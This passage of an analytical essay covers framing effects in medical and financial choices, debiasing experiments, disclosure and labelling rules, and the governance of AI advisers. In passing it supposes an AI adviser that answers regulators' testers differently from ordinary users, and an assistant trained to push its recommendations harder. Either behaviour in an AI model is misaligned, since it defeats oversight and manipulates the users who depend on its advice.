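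That experiment measured scores on a reflection test, not framing. Reflection tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. Many people say first, but the answer is second. People who pause over that question can find the mistake using only what is on the page, but those who pause over "200 people will be saved" find no mistake because the sentence is true. So asking people for reasons can make them more reflective while leaving them influenced by the frame.

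### Before the choice or after it

Sieck and Yates (1997) had one group write why their choice was the "smart thing to do" before making it. A second group knew they would have to write about their choice afterwards, and a control group wrote nothing. Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, reports that on the disease problem the framing effect was absent only in the group that wrote before choosing. On a second problem, about a scholarship, neither kind of request removed the effect.

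The success on the disease problem was also incomplete. LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that an 18-point gap remained between the wordings even among people who gave reasons. These people had also spent 50 minutes on the problem before choosing, which few patients will do for one line of a form. The writing may have helped, or the original wording may have faded from memory.

Timing explains some of the other results. The Princeton students received the request for a justification together with the choice, so they could pick an option and then find a reason for it. In most of the experiments where justification seemed to work, people wrote their reasons before choosing. Miller and Fagley's study is harder to classify because Woodhead describes the rationale as coming before the final choice, whereas LeBoeuf and Shafir describe the request as similar to their own.

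Even asking people to write down their reasons before they choose may come too late to free them from the frame. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013) explain in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences in studies of risky choice* that once a person favours one option, they start to judge new information in its favour, even before choosing. A patient who reads that "90 percent survive" surgery may favour it by the end of the sentence. If so, he will already be leaning towards surgery when he collects his reasons.

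### Asking for both sides

A more demanding request is to have people argue against their preferred option as well. Research on overconfidence offers some support for this. In a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools), people answered two-choice questions and listed reasons for or against the answer they had picked. Their confidence became more realistic only when they listed reasons against it, whereas most people list reasons in favour when asked to justify a choice.

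Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, applied the idea to framing. They gave 102 undergraduates three descriptions of medical treatments and had some of them list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three cases, but the students who made lists did not show it in either of those two.

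Woodhead ran a similar experiment with 63 younger adults, mostly students, and 61 older adults with an average age of 77. Everyone chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, based on figures for either survival or death. The figures came in three formats: how many patients had lived or died by certain dates, how many lived or died within each interval, and average life expectancy. Half the participants listed pros and cons first, and the others filled in an unrelated health questionnaire. The table gives the framing effect as the percentage who chose surgery under the survival wording minus the percentage who chose it under the mortality wording.

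| Participants and format | Unrelated questionnaire | Listing pros and cons |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, totals by date | 38 points | 22 points |
| Younger, by interval | 38 points | 17 points |
| Younger, life expectancy | 6 points | 18 points |
| Older, totals by date | 0 points | 45 points |
| Older, by interval | 43 points | 40 points |
| Older, life expectancy | 23 points | 17 points |

Woodhead concludes that the lists eliminated the framing effect among younger adults, because the gaps of 22 and 17 points were no longer statistically significant. But each percentage comes from only 13 to 16 people. With groups that small, the difference between a 38-point gap and a 22-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 50 points, so the lists may have helped a great deal, made no difference, or done some harm. Averaged over all six rows, the gap was about 25 points without the lists and 26 with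 them. Almashat and colleagues tested fewer people in all, and if they divided their students evenly between two wordings and two conditions, they had only about 25 in each group. Their result is encouraging, but it needs a much bigger replication.

In a second study with 257 people, Simon and colleagues made a more detailed request, asking participants to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. This removed the framing effect only for people with a high need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. It seems that a person can paraphrase "90 percent survive" as "nearly everybody gets through it" and still keep the original frame.

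People find arithmetic harder when they think within a frame. *Reducing the framing effect in older and younger adults by encouraging analytic processing* (Thomas and Millar, 2011) used gambles like these. In the first, a person receives $150 and chooses between a sure gain of $270 and a 90 percent chance of gaining $300. In the second, the person receives $450 and chooses between a sure loss of $30 and a 10 percent chance of losing $300. Working out the final sums shows that the two problems are identical. In both, the sure option leaves the person with $420, and the gamble gives a 90 percent chance of ending with $450 and a 10 percent chance of ending with $150.

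In the first experiment, 240 people worked through a series of such choices, stopping after every four to do another task. Those who multiplied sums of money by percentages showed a smaller framing effect than those who recalled amounts from earlier problems. In the second, with 272 people, Thomas and Millar told some participants to "think like a scientist" and others to follow their gut reactions. The effect was smaller among those told to think like a scientist, but this comparison may overstate the benefit of that instruction, since following their gut may have made the other group more susceptible to framing than usual. The calculation result is more useful, and the task resembles the rule about working out the missing percentage, though neither the calculations nor the scientific instruction required people to defend a choice.

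### One version or both

If framing sways people because they see only one description of a problem, thinking should help more once they have seen both. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested this with another 292 students, who answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart. Among students with a high need for cognition, 79 percent chose the same programme both times, compared with 65 percent of the other students.

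The students' first answers still depended on the frame. Overall, 25 percent chose the gamble if they first read about lives saved and 57 percent if they first read about deaths, and students who enjoyed thinking were no less affected than the rest. They were better only at recognizing the problem when it came back and at sticking to their first answer. Their consistency therefore didn't show independence from the frame, because the first wording had helped to produce that answer. When another team, Levin and colleagues (2002), separated the two versions by a week, people with a high need for cognition were no longer more consistent than others.

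*Framing, Fast and Slow* (Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, 2021) reports a more hopeful result from 1,846 people who took part in two sessions at least a day apart. Some had to decide quickly and others slowly, and deciding slowly made choices more consistent across frames. The large sample makes this better evidence for slowing down than the small studies. But people can be consistent because they resist both wordings or because they remember their first answer, and only resistance would help a patient who sees a single leaflet.

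Rewriting the problem can have the same result as showing its other version. *An information processing view of framing effects* (Jou, Shanteau and Harris, 1996) reports that the framing effect disappeared when the problems explained how the gains and losses were connected. This requires less of the reader, but someone else has to rewrite the problem.

### Older people

Age matters here because older people make many medical decisions. *Framing effects in younger and older adults* (Kim, Goldstein and colleagues, 2005) found that older adults were more susceptible to framing than younger ones under ordinary conditions, but that the two groups did not differ when they had to justify their choices. Kim and colleagues conclude that older people can think more systematically when prompted.

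Woodhead's results show no sign of the benefit that Kim and colleagues found. When older adults listed pros and cons, the framing effect was almost unchanged in one format. In another, they showed a 45-point effect where the control group showed none, though with so few people that increase may be due to chance.

The older participants' written answers may partly explain this. When Woodhead asked which information had mattered most, younger adults gave an average of 3.3 reasons based on the material, and older adults gave 1.4. Many older people drew instead on the experiences of friends and relatives, such as a neighbour who had found radiation very painful. Their lists may also have favoured advantages over disadvantages. In *Age Differences in Choice Satisfaction*, Kim, Healey and colleagues (2008) asked people to evaluate products before choosing one, and older adults listed more good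 points and fewer bad ones than younger adults did. A form that asks for disadvantages will not give much protection to someone who finds it hard to think of them.

A neighbour's experience may still be a reasonable basis for a choice, because it comes from outside the leaflet and may tell the patient something about pain that survival figures leave out. In Woodhead's study, older adults who had cared for someone or received care, or who knew someone with cancer, seemed less prone to framing. But Woodhead counted people as framed if they switched treatments between formats, even though each person saw only one wording throughout. This measured how readily people changed their choices, so the finding is little evidence about framing.

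### Knowing that someone will ask

Outside the laboratory, people usually justify their choices to somebody, such as a spouse, a manager or a doctor. Psychologists call the expectation of having to do so accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. They should not know what the audience thinks, and they should believe that the audience is well informed and cares how they reached their decision.

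Under other conditions, accountability can do harm. People who learn only after making a choice that they must justify it tend to look for arguments that defend it. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to shift towards it, which saves them the effort of thinking the question through. Both conditions apply to a patient who signs a consent form and is then asked to explain the decision to the surgeon who recommended the operation.

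Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability works best on errors that people can correct by paying closer attention to the information they have. With framing, that information carries the frame. Someone who expects questions about "90 percent survive" can prepare by studying the 90 percent without considering the 10 percent who die. This may be why Igou and Bless found larger framing effects among people they had made accountable.

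### Reasons that come from the adviser

In most of these experiments, people had only a short description and had to come up with reasons themselves. An adviser usually supplies reasons too. Suppose the heart patient's AI adviser recommends surgery because 90 percent of patients survive, most go home within a week and many can climb stairs again by the spring. If the form then asks him why he wants the operation, he can copy out these three good reasons without considering anything the adviser left out. He may also become more confident in the choice because he can now defend it.

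Asking the patient to justify his choice can still help if the timing and the questions are right. Before he sees the recommendation, he could write down what he wants from the treatment, so that there is at least a record that he wants to spend the winter in his own house. After seeing it, he could give the best reason against surgery and say how many patients out of 100 die. If he can't, he and his doctor will know that the reasons on the form came from the adviser. An adviser could ask for all of this itself during a conversation. But the patient could answer every question well and still not find out that the survival figures came from people in their fifties.

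## What can advisers be required to do about frames, and does it work?

If advisers had been required to say whom survival figures describe, the heart patient could have learned that his came from younger people, which he could not have worked out by reasoning alone. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards are a voluntary checklist, drawn up by researchers, doctors and patients, for leaflets and websites that help people choose a treatment. The 2006 version recommends giving the chances of an outcome for a defined group of people over a defined period, and letting patients see figures for their own situation, such as their age. It also recommends using both positive and negative frames, for example by showing survival and death rates together.

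Rules about framing vary in how much they demand of advisers. The mildest is a general duty to be fair and not misleading. Others require advisers to disclose any interest in the choice, use a fixed format for figures, or give both descriptions. The most demanding would require advisers to challenge the user's own description. A more demanding rule isn't always harder to enforce, since anyone can see whether a label gives both percentages, while experienced regulators may disagree about whether an advertisement is fair.

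### A general duty to be fair

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to make their communications "fair, clear and not misleading". A firm that mentions the benefits of an investment must also indicate the risks fairly and prominently. American brokers follow a similar rule from FINRA, the industry's own regulator. A qualified senior employee must approve most of a brokerage's advertising to the public before the brokerage uses it, and FINRA reviews some of it too. Much of the remaining checking happens afterwards, when a customer complains or a regulator investigates.

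This duty is broad, which makes it useful against emphasis framing. A brochure with four pages on returns and one line on losses can breach it even if every sentence is true and the drafters of the duty did not foresee that layout. The duty is less useful against equivalency framing. "90 percent survive" is accurate and clear, and few regulators would call it misleading, so an adviser can usually pick the more attractive of two equivalent figures without breaching the duty.

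### Disclosing the adviser's interest

Disclosure rules require advisers to tell users why a description might be slanted, but not to change it. Lawmakers often turn to these rules first. Cain, in the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes how American regulators made audit firms reveal what their clients paid them, and how business channels began to require stock analysts to disclose their conflicts of interest on air. Compliance is easy to check because the disclosure is either there or missing. But users still have to guess how much the adviser's interest has distorted the advice, and then adjust for it. This leaves them with most of the effort, which adviser-side measures are supposed to avoid.

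In an experiment published under the same title, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether users manage this. They asked 147 students to play a game about the value of six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and then wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for how accurate the estimator's answer was, and others for how high it was. Some estimators with a conflicted adviser read a note in large type about how the adviser earned money, while others were not told.

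| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high answers, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high answers, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who disclosed a conflict suggested values $7.10 above their own private estimates, compared with $3.32 for those whose conflict stayed hidden. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who knows about the conflict, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. With disclosure, the gap between the advice and the estimators' answers grew by about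 $2.50, but the advice rose by $4.

The harm to the estimators is less clear than the change in the advice. With disclosure, their average answer was within two cents of the true average, because they tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their estimates. But their individual answers were further from the truth, and they earned less, though the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

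Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 people, that dealt with some of these problems. It used four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four houses and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high answers suggested $236,137 when the conflict stayed hidden and $255,394 when they disclosed it. So advisers exaggerated more after disclosure even when participants knew more about what they were valuing and a partner could learn to distrust them.

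Later work explains when this happens. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) report further experiments in which both strategic exaggeration and moral licensing led advisers to give more biased advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

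Disclosure has also worked in some experiments. In three by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers could avoid conflicts of interest, and many did so in order to have only their independence to disclose. The law professor Christopher Robertson found that a disclosure mandate helped laypeople when they could also consult an unbiased adviser, but that it could hurt them when the conflicted advice happened to be sound, presumably because they discounted it. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) warn that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose surgeon is paid per operation is unlikely to see the bias so clearly, and the surgeon may not notice it either.

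Disclosure therefore seems useful for pressing advisers to give up their conflicts of interest and for prompting clients to get a second opinion, but it is a poor way to correct a slanted description. Moral licensing may not affect an AI adviser as it does a person, but a company that expects users to discount its assistant's recommendations could still train the assistant to recommend more forcefully.

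### A fixed format

Some rules dictate the adviser's wording. In Britain and the European Union, brokers that sell contracts for difference, a risky way of betting on prices, must display the percentage of their retail customers' accounts that lose money. Regulators can check the figure against the broker's records. The rule imposes a loss frame, since brokers don't have to display the percentage of accounts that make money.

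Jolls and Sunstein made the general case for rules like this in *Debiasing Through Law* (2006). They argue that the law can sometimes reduce people's mistakes. Lawmakers often assume instead that the mistakes will continue, and try to protect people from the results, for example by banning a product. If women underestimate the value of breast self-examination, a public message can describe what they stand to lose by skipping it. A government could also require sellers to describe a product's possible harms rather than its benefits.

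In *Beyond Nudging*, Godi accepts the breast cancer example but doubts that it generalizes. An agency that mandates a loss frame has to know which way people are mistaken, and by roughly how much, or it may replace one error with another. Most markets are more complicated than self-examination, and companies lobby over the wording. The choice of frame may also have less effect than the theory predicts. A Cochrane review of framing in health messages (Akl and colleagues, 2011), which covered 35 studies and 16,342 people, found little or no difference in persuasiveness between positive and negative descriptions of the same attribute (0.07 standard deviations). Loss messages did make screening seem more effective than gain messages did, by 0.30 standard deviations.

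A fixed format can also be meant to improve understanding. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. A company can truthfully advertise that the drug halves the risk, or that it prevents one heart attack for every 100 people who take it. Another Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues, from the same year, pooled 35 studies of such formats. People understood the relative figure ("halves") no better than the absolute one, but they thought the benefit was larger (by 0.41 standard deviations) and found it more persuasive (by 0.66 standard deviations). Presenting chances as counts of people instead of percentages or probabilities improved understanding by 0.69 standard deviations.

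That is good evidence for requiring absolute risks and counts. It also shows that, without such a rule, an adviser can choose a figure that is more persuasive but leaves people no better informed. But the rule covers only how advisers present a number. "90 out of 100 patients survive" is a count, but it leaves out the 10 who die. The heart patient's adviser could also use that wording with figures from the wrong age group.

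### Both descriptions

An obvious remedy for the equivalency frame in "90 out of 100 survive" is to require advisers to say how many die as well. American shoppers see a version of this on packets of minced beef. Godi recounts that in 1982 the meat inspection service told manufacturers they could print a claim such as "95% Fat Free" if the label also gave the amount of fat. The service already approved labels, so it could check this before the product reached a shop.

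Agencies can interpret the same problem differently. In 1991 the meat inspectors and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates most other food, both proposed requiring the fat content next to any such claim. Two years later, the inspectors kept the idea, but the FDA restricted "percent fat-free" claims to low-fat foods. The inspectors' rule accidentally barred most minced beef from carrying a "percent lean" label because the beef was too fatty to qualify. They fixed this in 2010, and the label can now give the lean and fat percentages together.

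Experiments on giving people both descriptions have had mixed results. Godi compares six studies of medical choices. In four of them, the choices of people who saw both wordings fell between those of people who saw only the positive one and people who saw only the negative one. The clearest result comes from Druckman's *Evaluating Framing Effects* (2001), in which 320 students answered the disease problem in terms of lives saved, deaths, or both. The choices of students who saw both differed reliably from those of each of the other two groups, and the order of the two figures made no difference. But the order did matter in a later study of a vaccine.

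Godi then surveyed about 800 American adults, who rated how likely they were to buy five products. One group saw only negative descriptions, another saw only positive ones, and two groups saw both, in opposite orders. The order made no detectable difference. For petrol, people were far less likely to say they would buy when the price gap was described as a card surcharge than as a cash discount. People who saw both descriptions fell in between and differed reliably from both groups that saw only one. Wording had no detectable effect for yogurt or T-shirts. For soup, the effect was reversed, and people preferred the label that mentioned fat.

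For minced beef, people who saw both percentages were more willing to buy than those who saw only the fat percentage, but they did not differ reliably from those who saw only the fat-free percentage. Sellers who are free to choose print the fat-free figure, so the survey provides no evidence that adding the fat percentage would change what shoppers buy. The petrol result suggests that requiring both descriptions has more effect where the original frame is strong.

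DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions suggests that a rule requiring advisers to add the missing number may not be enough. A surgeon who says "90 percent survive and 10 percent do not survive" has given both numbers without mentioning death. A rule for surgeons would have to require the word "die" as well as the second number.

Decision aids usually combine both frames with other help, such as diagrams and questions about what matters to the patient. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 trials found that people who used an aid were nearly twice as likely to judge their risks accurately as people who received usual care. The review can't show how much of that gain came from presenting both frames. Following international standards for decision aids is voluntary in most places, although Washington State certifies aids against criteria based on them.

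In the United States, a duty to give both descriptions may also face a free-speech challenge. New York allowed shops to offer a discount for cash but not to impose an equivalent surcharge for cards, and some merchants sued. In 2017 the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the law was a permissible regulation of commercial speech. New York's highest court later interpreted the law as requiring shops to post the full price in dollars for card users. If a shop also posts its cash price, customers can compare the two figures without needing the word "discount" or "surcharge" to explain the difference. Godi argues that a duty to add a true and equivalent figure is easier to defend than a ban on one description, because it adds information and leaves the choice to the customer.

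### Challenging the user's own description

Rules about labels and leaflets cover only what the adviser writes. The heart patient may bring his own frame and ask, "Should I really have an operation that kills one in ten people?" An adviser who simply answers him complies with those rules but leaves his frame uncorrected. A duty to challenge the patient's description would require the adviser to point out that nine in ten survive before answering.

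This is the only kind of mandate that covers frames the user picked up elsewhere, from a brochure, a relative or another adviser. It is also the most intrusive. If the patient says he doesn't want to leave his wife alone, he is telling the adviser what he cares about, and a correction would be out of place. Someone has to decide which descriptions need correcting, and a neutral description may not always exist.

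Such a duty would be expensive to check with human advisers because somebody would have to listen to their conversations. Regulators could use recordings or send in people posing as customers, but they could cover only a small sample. With an AI adviser, a tester can submit the same question in two wordings thousands of times and compare the answers. AI systems are therefore unusually well suited to this kind of mandate, provided they answer ordinary users the same way they answer testers.

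### The rules for AI advisers

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's summary in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes "avoiding steering users with an agenda" and being objective by default. According to *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, from the technology site Maginative, this covers steering by selective emphasis or omission, so a model discussing climate policy should give both the economic and the environmental arguments. The Spec's February 2025 version also came close to a rule about the user's own frame. Under that version, the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A model could comply by ignoring a slanted description without telling the user about the slant.

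Some of these rules are only defaults. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the instruction to assume an objective point of view among the user-level rules, which users can override. That makes sense for someone who wants help writing a one-sided speech. But developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also change many defaults, and their customers may not know which ones. Maginative reports that developers may not present a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and that OpenAI may restrict access for developers who break its policies.

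Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, treats creating a false impression through selective framing as a kind of deception, even if each statement is true. It also directs Claude to respect people's epistemic autonomy, meaning their ability to reason their way to their own conclusions. This requires more than balanced figures, because a model could provide those and still encourage people to stop thinking for themselves. The constitution does not fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialized models.

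In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the White House budget director, tells US agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in contracts for language models. Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Agencies must collect certain documents from vendors and give their own staff a way to report violations. They may ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political subjects, and may terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued a letter on applying the principles to its own purchasing.

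These principles leave large gaps in protection against framing. They do not cover national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the government extends them. The ban on deliberately building in partisan judgments exempts judgments that the user prompts, so a leading question can get a partisan answer without anyone breaking the rule. The ban also doesn't cover framing that has nothing to do with ideology, such as giving a survival rate without the matching death rate.

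The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban might well cover a system that deliberately frightened patients into needless surgery, but it almost certainly would not cover one that habitually wrote "90 percent survive".

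| Rule | Legally binding? | Does it address framing? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No | Yes, including selective emphasis | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's constitution | No | Yes, where it creates a false impression | Anthropic |
| US procurement principles | Yes, for agencies, and for vendors through their contracts | Not by name | The agencies, using vendors' documents and users' reports |
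| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Yes | Only in severe cases | National authorities |

The binding rules thus contain little about framing. Companies wrote the more specific rules and also judge whether their own models comply. Older laws fill part of the gap. For example, a British financial firm that gives advice through a chatbot still has to be fair, clear and not misleading.

### Protection without effort

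An adviser can also reduce a frame's influence without changing the description. In *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave people the disease problem and, for some of them, labelled each programme with a political party's name. People who supported a party tended to follow its label, and the wording had much less influence. People who trusted the source did not have to restate the options or remember a lesson about framing.

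This makes people's choices stable across descriptions, but the choices then depend on the adviser instead of the wording. If the party had backed the worse programme, its supporters would probably have chosen that one just as consistently. Requiring advisers to give both descriptions is safer in this respect, because it gives users figures they can check and does not tell them what to choose.

A mandate's main strength is that it reaches people who make no effort. A tired patient who reads one line of a leaflet will see the death rate if the rule requires it on that line. Neither a training course nor a form for writing down reasons can guarantee that. Mandates may do the most for people whom boosts tend to leave out.

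The main weakness of a specific rule is that it protects people only from descriptions its drafters foresaw. The rule on fat percentages applies when a manufacturer chooses to make a percentage claim, so a company can avoid it by printing "hearty" or "farmhouse" instead. Cain found that people similarly go out of their way, even at some disadvantage to themselves, to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a duty to disclose. A surgeon who has to give both rates can still call the operation routine. The 78-year-old's adviser could give both rates for men of his age without asking what he wants from the treatment.

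## Is there always a correct frame for an adviser to restore?

An adviser who corrects slanted descriptions needs to know what an unslanted one looks like. This seems easy for survival figures, since a patient who accepts surgery after reading "90 percent survive" and refuses it after reading "10 percent die" has apparently made an error. That verdict rests on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In 1990 Tversky and colleagues called it "normatively unassailable".

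McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that a framing effect is an error only if the wording carries no useful information of its own and the person already has a definite preference for the wording to distort. The first condition can fail even for a plain survival rate.

### What a choice of words gives away

People don't use "half full" and "half empty" interchangeably, even though both describe the same cup. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) gave participants one full cup and one empty cup. Participants were told to pour water from one into the other, then set "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked spot. Both cups then held the same amount, so either one fit the request. Yet participants were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked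 for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. A questionnaire showed that they had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

Speakers follow the same pattern and tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected. Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality* describes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white, while others had five white and one black, and the researchers had secretly weighted them. When black came up three times, 83 percent of people reported the number of black rolls if black was the rare colour on their die, but only 36 percent did if it was the common one.

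A listener can learn something from a speaker's choice of wording. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient thinks a new treatment is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and that doctors use survival wording for 80 percent of the better treatments and 40 percent of the worse ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient who hears "90 percent survive" should raise the chance that the treatment is better from 50 to 67 percent, and one who hears "10 percent die" should lower it to 25 percent. The two statements are logically equivalent, but the doctor's choice between them is evidence about the treatment. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. On their account, a framing effect is irrational only if the two wordings convey the same relevant information, including what a listener can infer from the speaker's choice.

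A speaker's choice of words can also reveal their opinion. In another of their experiments, people read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless and then described its record to a manager. Both teams had the same numbers of successes and failures, but people were more likely to report the brilliant team's record as a success rate.

McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Leong and colleagues which suggests that such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. One group read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and rated the player more highly after reading "made". A second group read the same descriptions and guessed how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" tended to guess lower. A third group saw both figures, so the description wasn't slanted, along with a guess from someone in the second group.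 They still rated the player more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made". In a further experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, presumably because they already knew what was typical, but they were as susceptible as anyone else to the way a medical treatment was described.

Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, applies the argument to heart surgery. A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know the chance of surviving without it, which neither "90 percent survive" nor "10 percent die" provides. So the patient looks for a clue in the doctor's wording. This can help because 80 to 94 percent of participants in hypothetical experiments chose survival wording when the alternative led to lower survival. A doctor may also prefer hinting to recommending, either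 because they fear a lawsuit or because they have only a gut feeling to support a recommendation.

Gigerenzer suggests that doctors who want to stay neutral give both the survival and death rates. That removes the hint, but it doesn't tell patients what they were trying to infer from it, which is how surgery compares with declining it. If 90 percent survive with surgery and 70 percent without it, a patient who hears only "90 percent survive and 10 percent die" may end up knowing less than one who heard a sincere "90 percent survive". The basketball results suggest that adding the figure for the alternative is a better correction, so a rule that requires only the operation's survival and death rates omits the most useful number.

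### How much a hint is worth

A leaked hint is only as reliable as the speaker's knowledge and good faith. In the Bayes' rule example, "survive" was informative because doctors used it twice as often for the better treatments. An advertiser who uses "survive" for every treatment gives the reader no reason to revise the initial estimate of 50 percent. The credit-card industry lobbied for the phrase "cash discount" because of its effect on customers, so a shopper who took it as a sign of a good price would have been misled.

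An adviser's honesty isn't enough either, because a sincere recommendation can rest on the wrong evidence. If the surgeon had relied on survival figures from patients in their fifties, "90 percent survive" would have been a sincere but bad recommendation to the 78-year-old heart patient. The patient would also have found it harder to ask for the reasons behind it, because the surgeon never stated it as a recommendation.

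People do adjust for a speaker's motives to some extent. When Leong (2018) gave speakers and listeners conflicting interests, speakers no longer chose frames consistently, and listeners no longer drew systematically different conclusions from different frames. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect weakened consistently when speaker and listener had to compete, but only occasionally when the speaker had less freedom to choose the wording.

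This is good evidence that listeners treat frames partly as messages from someone. It is weaker evidence that doing so protects them, because competition reduced the effect without eliminating it, and real advisers seldom announce that they are competing with their clients. In the coin-jar experiments, people still discounted advice too little when their advisers disclosed a conflict of interest.

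Leakage also explains some framing effects better than others. In the disease problem, the same wording applies to both programmes, so leakage could explain the effect only if "saved" pointed to the sure programme in particular. Sher and McKenzie tested this by letting people describe each programme as they liked. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But people tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas each version of the standard problem uses only one. McKenzie and colleagues still regard leakage as unproven for problems of this type.

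### When there is no settled preference to protect

Description invariance also requires a definite preference. Economic theory usually assumes that a person comparing two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either would make them prefer it. McKenzie and colleagues think this is unrealistic. Someone may value a hat somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price at which they would stop wanting it.

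The same vagueness can affect a medical choice. Suppose the heart patient scores treatments on independence and survival, and values a point of independence at somewhere between two and three points of survival. A treatment scoring 5 on each is better than one scoring 4 on independence and 6 on survival, since he gains a point of independence worth at least two points of survival and gives up only one. But if the second treatment scores 7.5 on survival, choosing the first means giving up 2.5 points of survival for something worth between two and three, and his values don't determine which treatment is better. If one leaflet then leads him to choose the first and another leads him to choose the second, neither choice goes against his values.

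McKenzie and colleagues admit that individually harmless choices can add up to a loss, as with the pairs of gambles that left Tversky and Kahneman's respondents $10 worse off. They doubt that this happens often outside the laboratory. Even if they are right, the leaflet's writer has settled a question that the patient left open, and the patient might mind if he knew. But an adviser who wants to undo that influence has no earlier preference to restore and can only help the patient form one.

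Emphasis framing, in which descriptions stress different considerations, makes this problem much more common. An adviser describing heart surgery could mention the years gained, the risk of a stroke, the weeks of recovery, the burden on the patient's wife, the chance of spending the winter at home, nursing costs, scars and the drive to the hospital. No description includes everything, and one that tried would bury the points that mattered to the patient. Giving every consideration equal space isn't neutral either, because recovery gets one paragraph as a single item but four if the adviser divides it into pain, sleep, mobility and mood.

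Some descriptions are still worse than others. An adviser can get a fact wrong, leave out a risk that most patients would want to know about, or ignore something the patient asked for. Correcting these faults doesn't require a perfectly balanced account. The remaining choices are a matter of judgment, and two honest advisers could make them differently.

### Bermúdez's defence of conflicting frames

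The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects more radically. In the book *Frame It Again* (2020) and a 2022 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Bermúdez argues that a rational person can have different preferences about an act under two frames while knowing that it is the same act.

One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Orthodox decision theory would treat these preferences as incoherent. Bermúdez replies that each frame draws attention to reasons that bear on the decision, and that a king who could see only one frame would understand his position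 less well.

According to McKenzie and colleagues' summary, Bermúdez thinks that rational choice in such a conflict takes the flexibility to enter into each point of view, then think critically about what the views share and where they differ. If the conflict remains unresolved after that, a preference that changes with the frame may be a sign of this flexibility. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but does not use it to excuse the usual answers to the disease problem.

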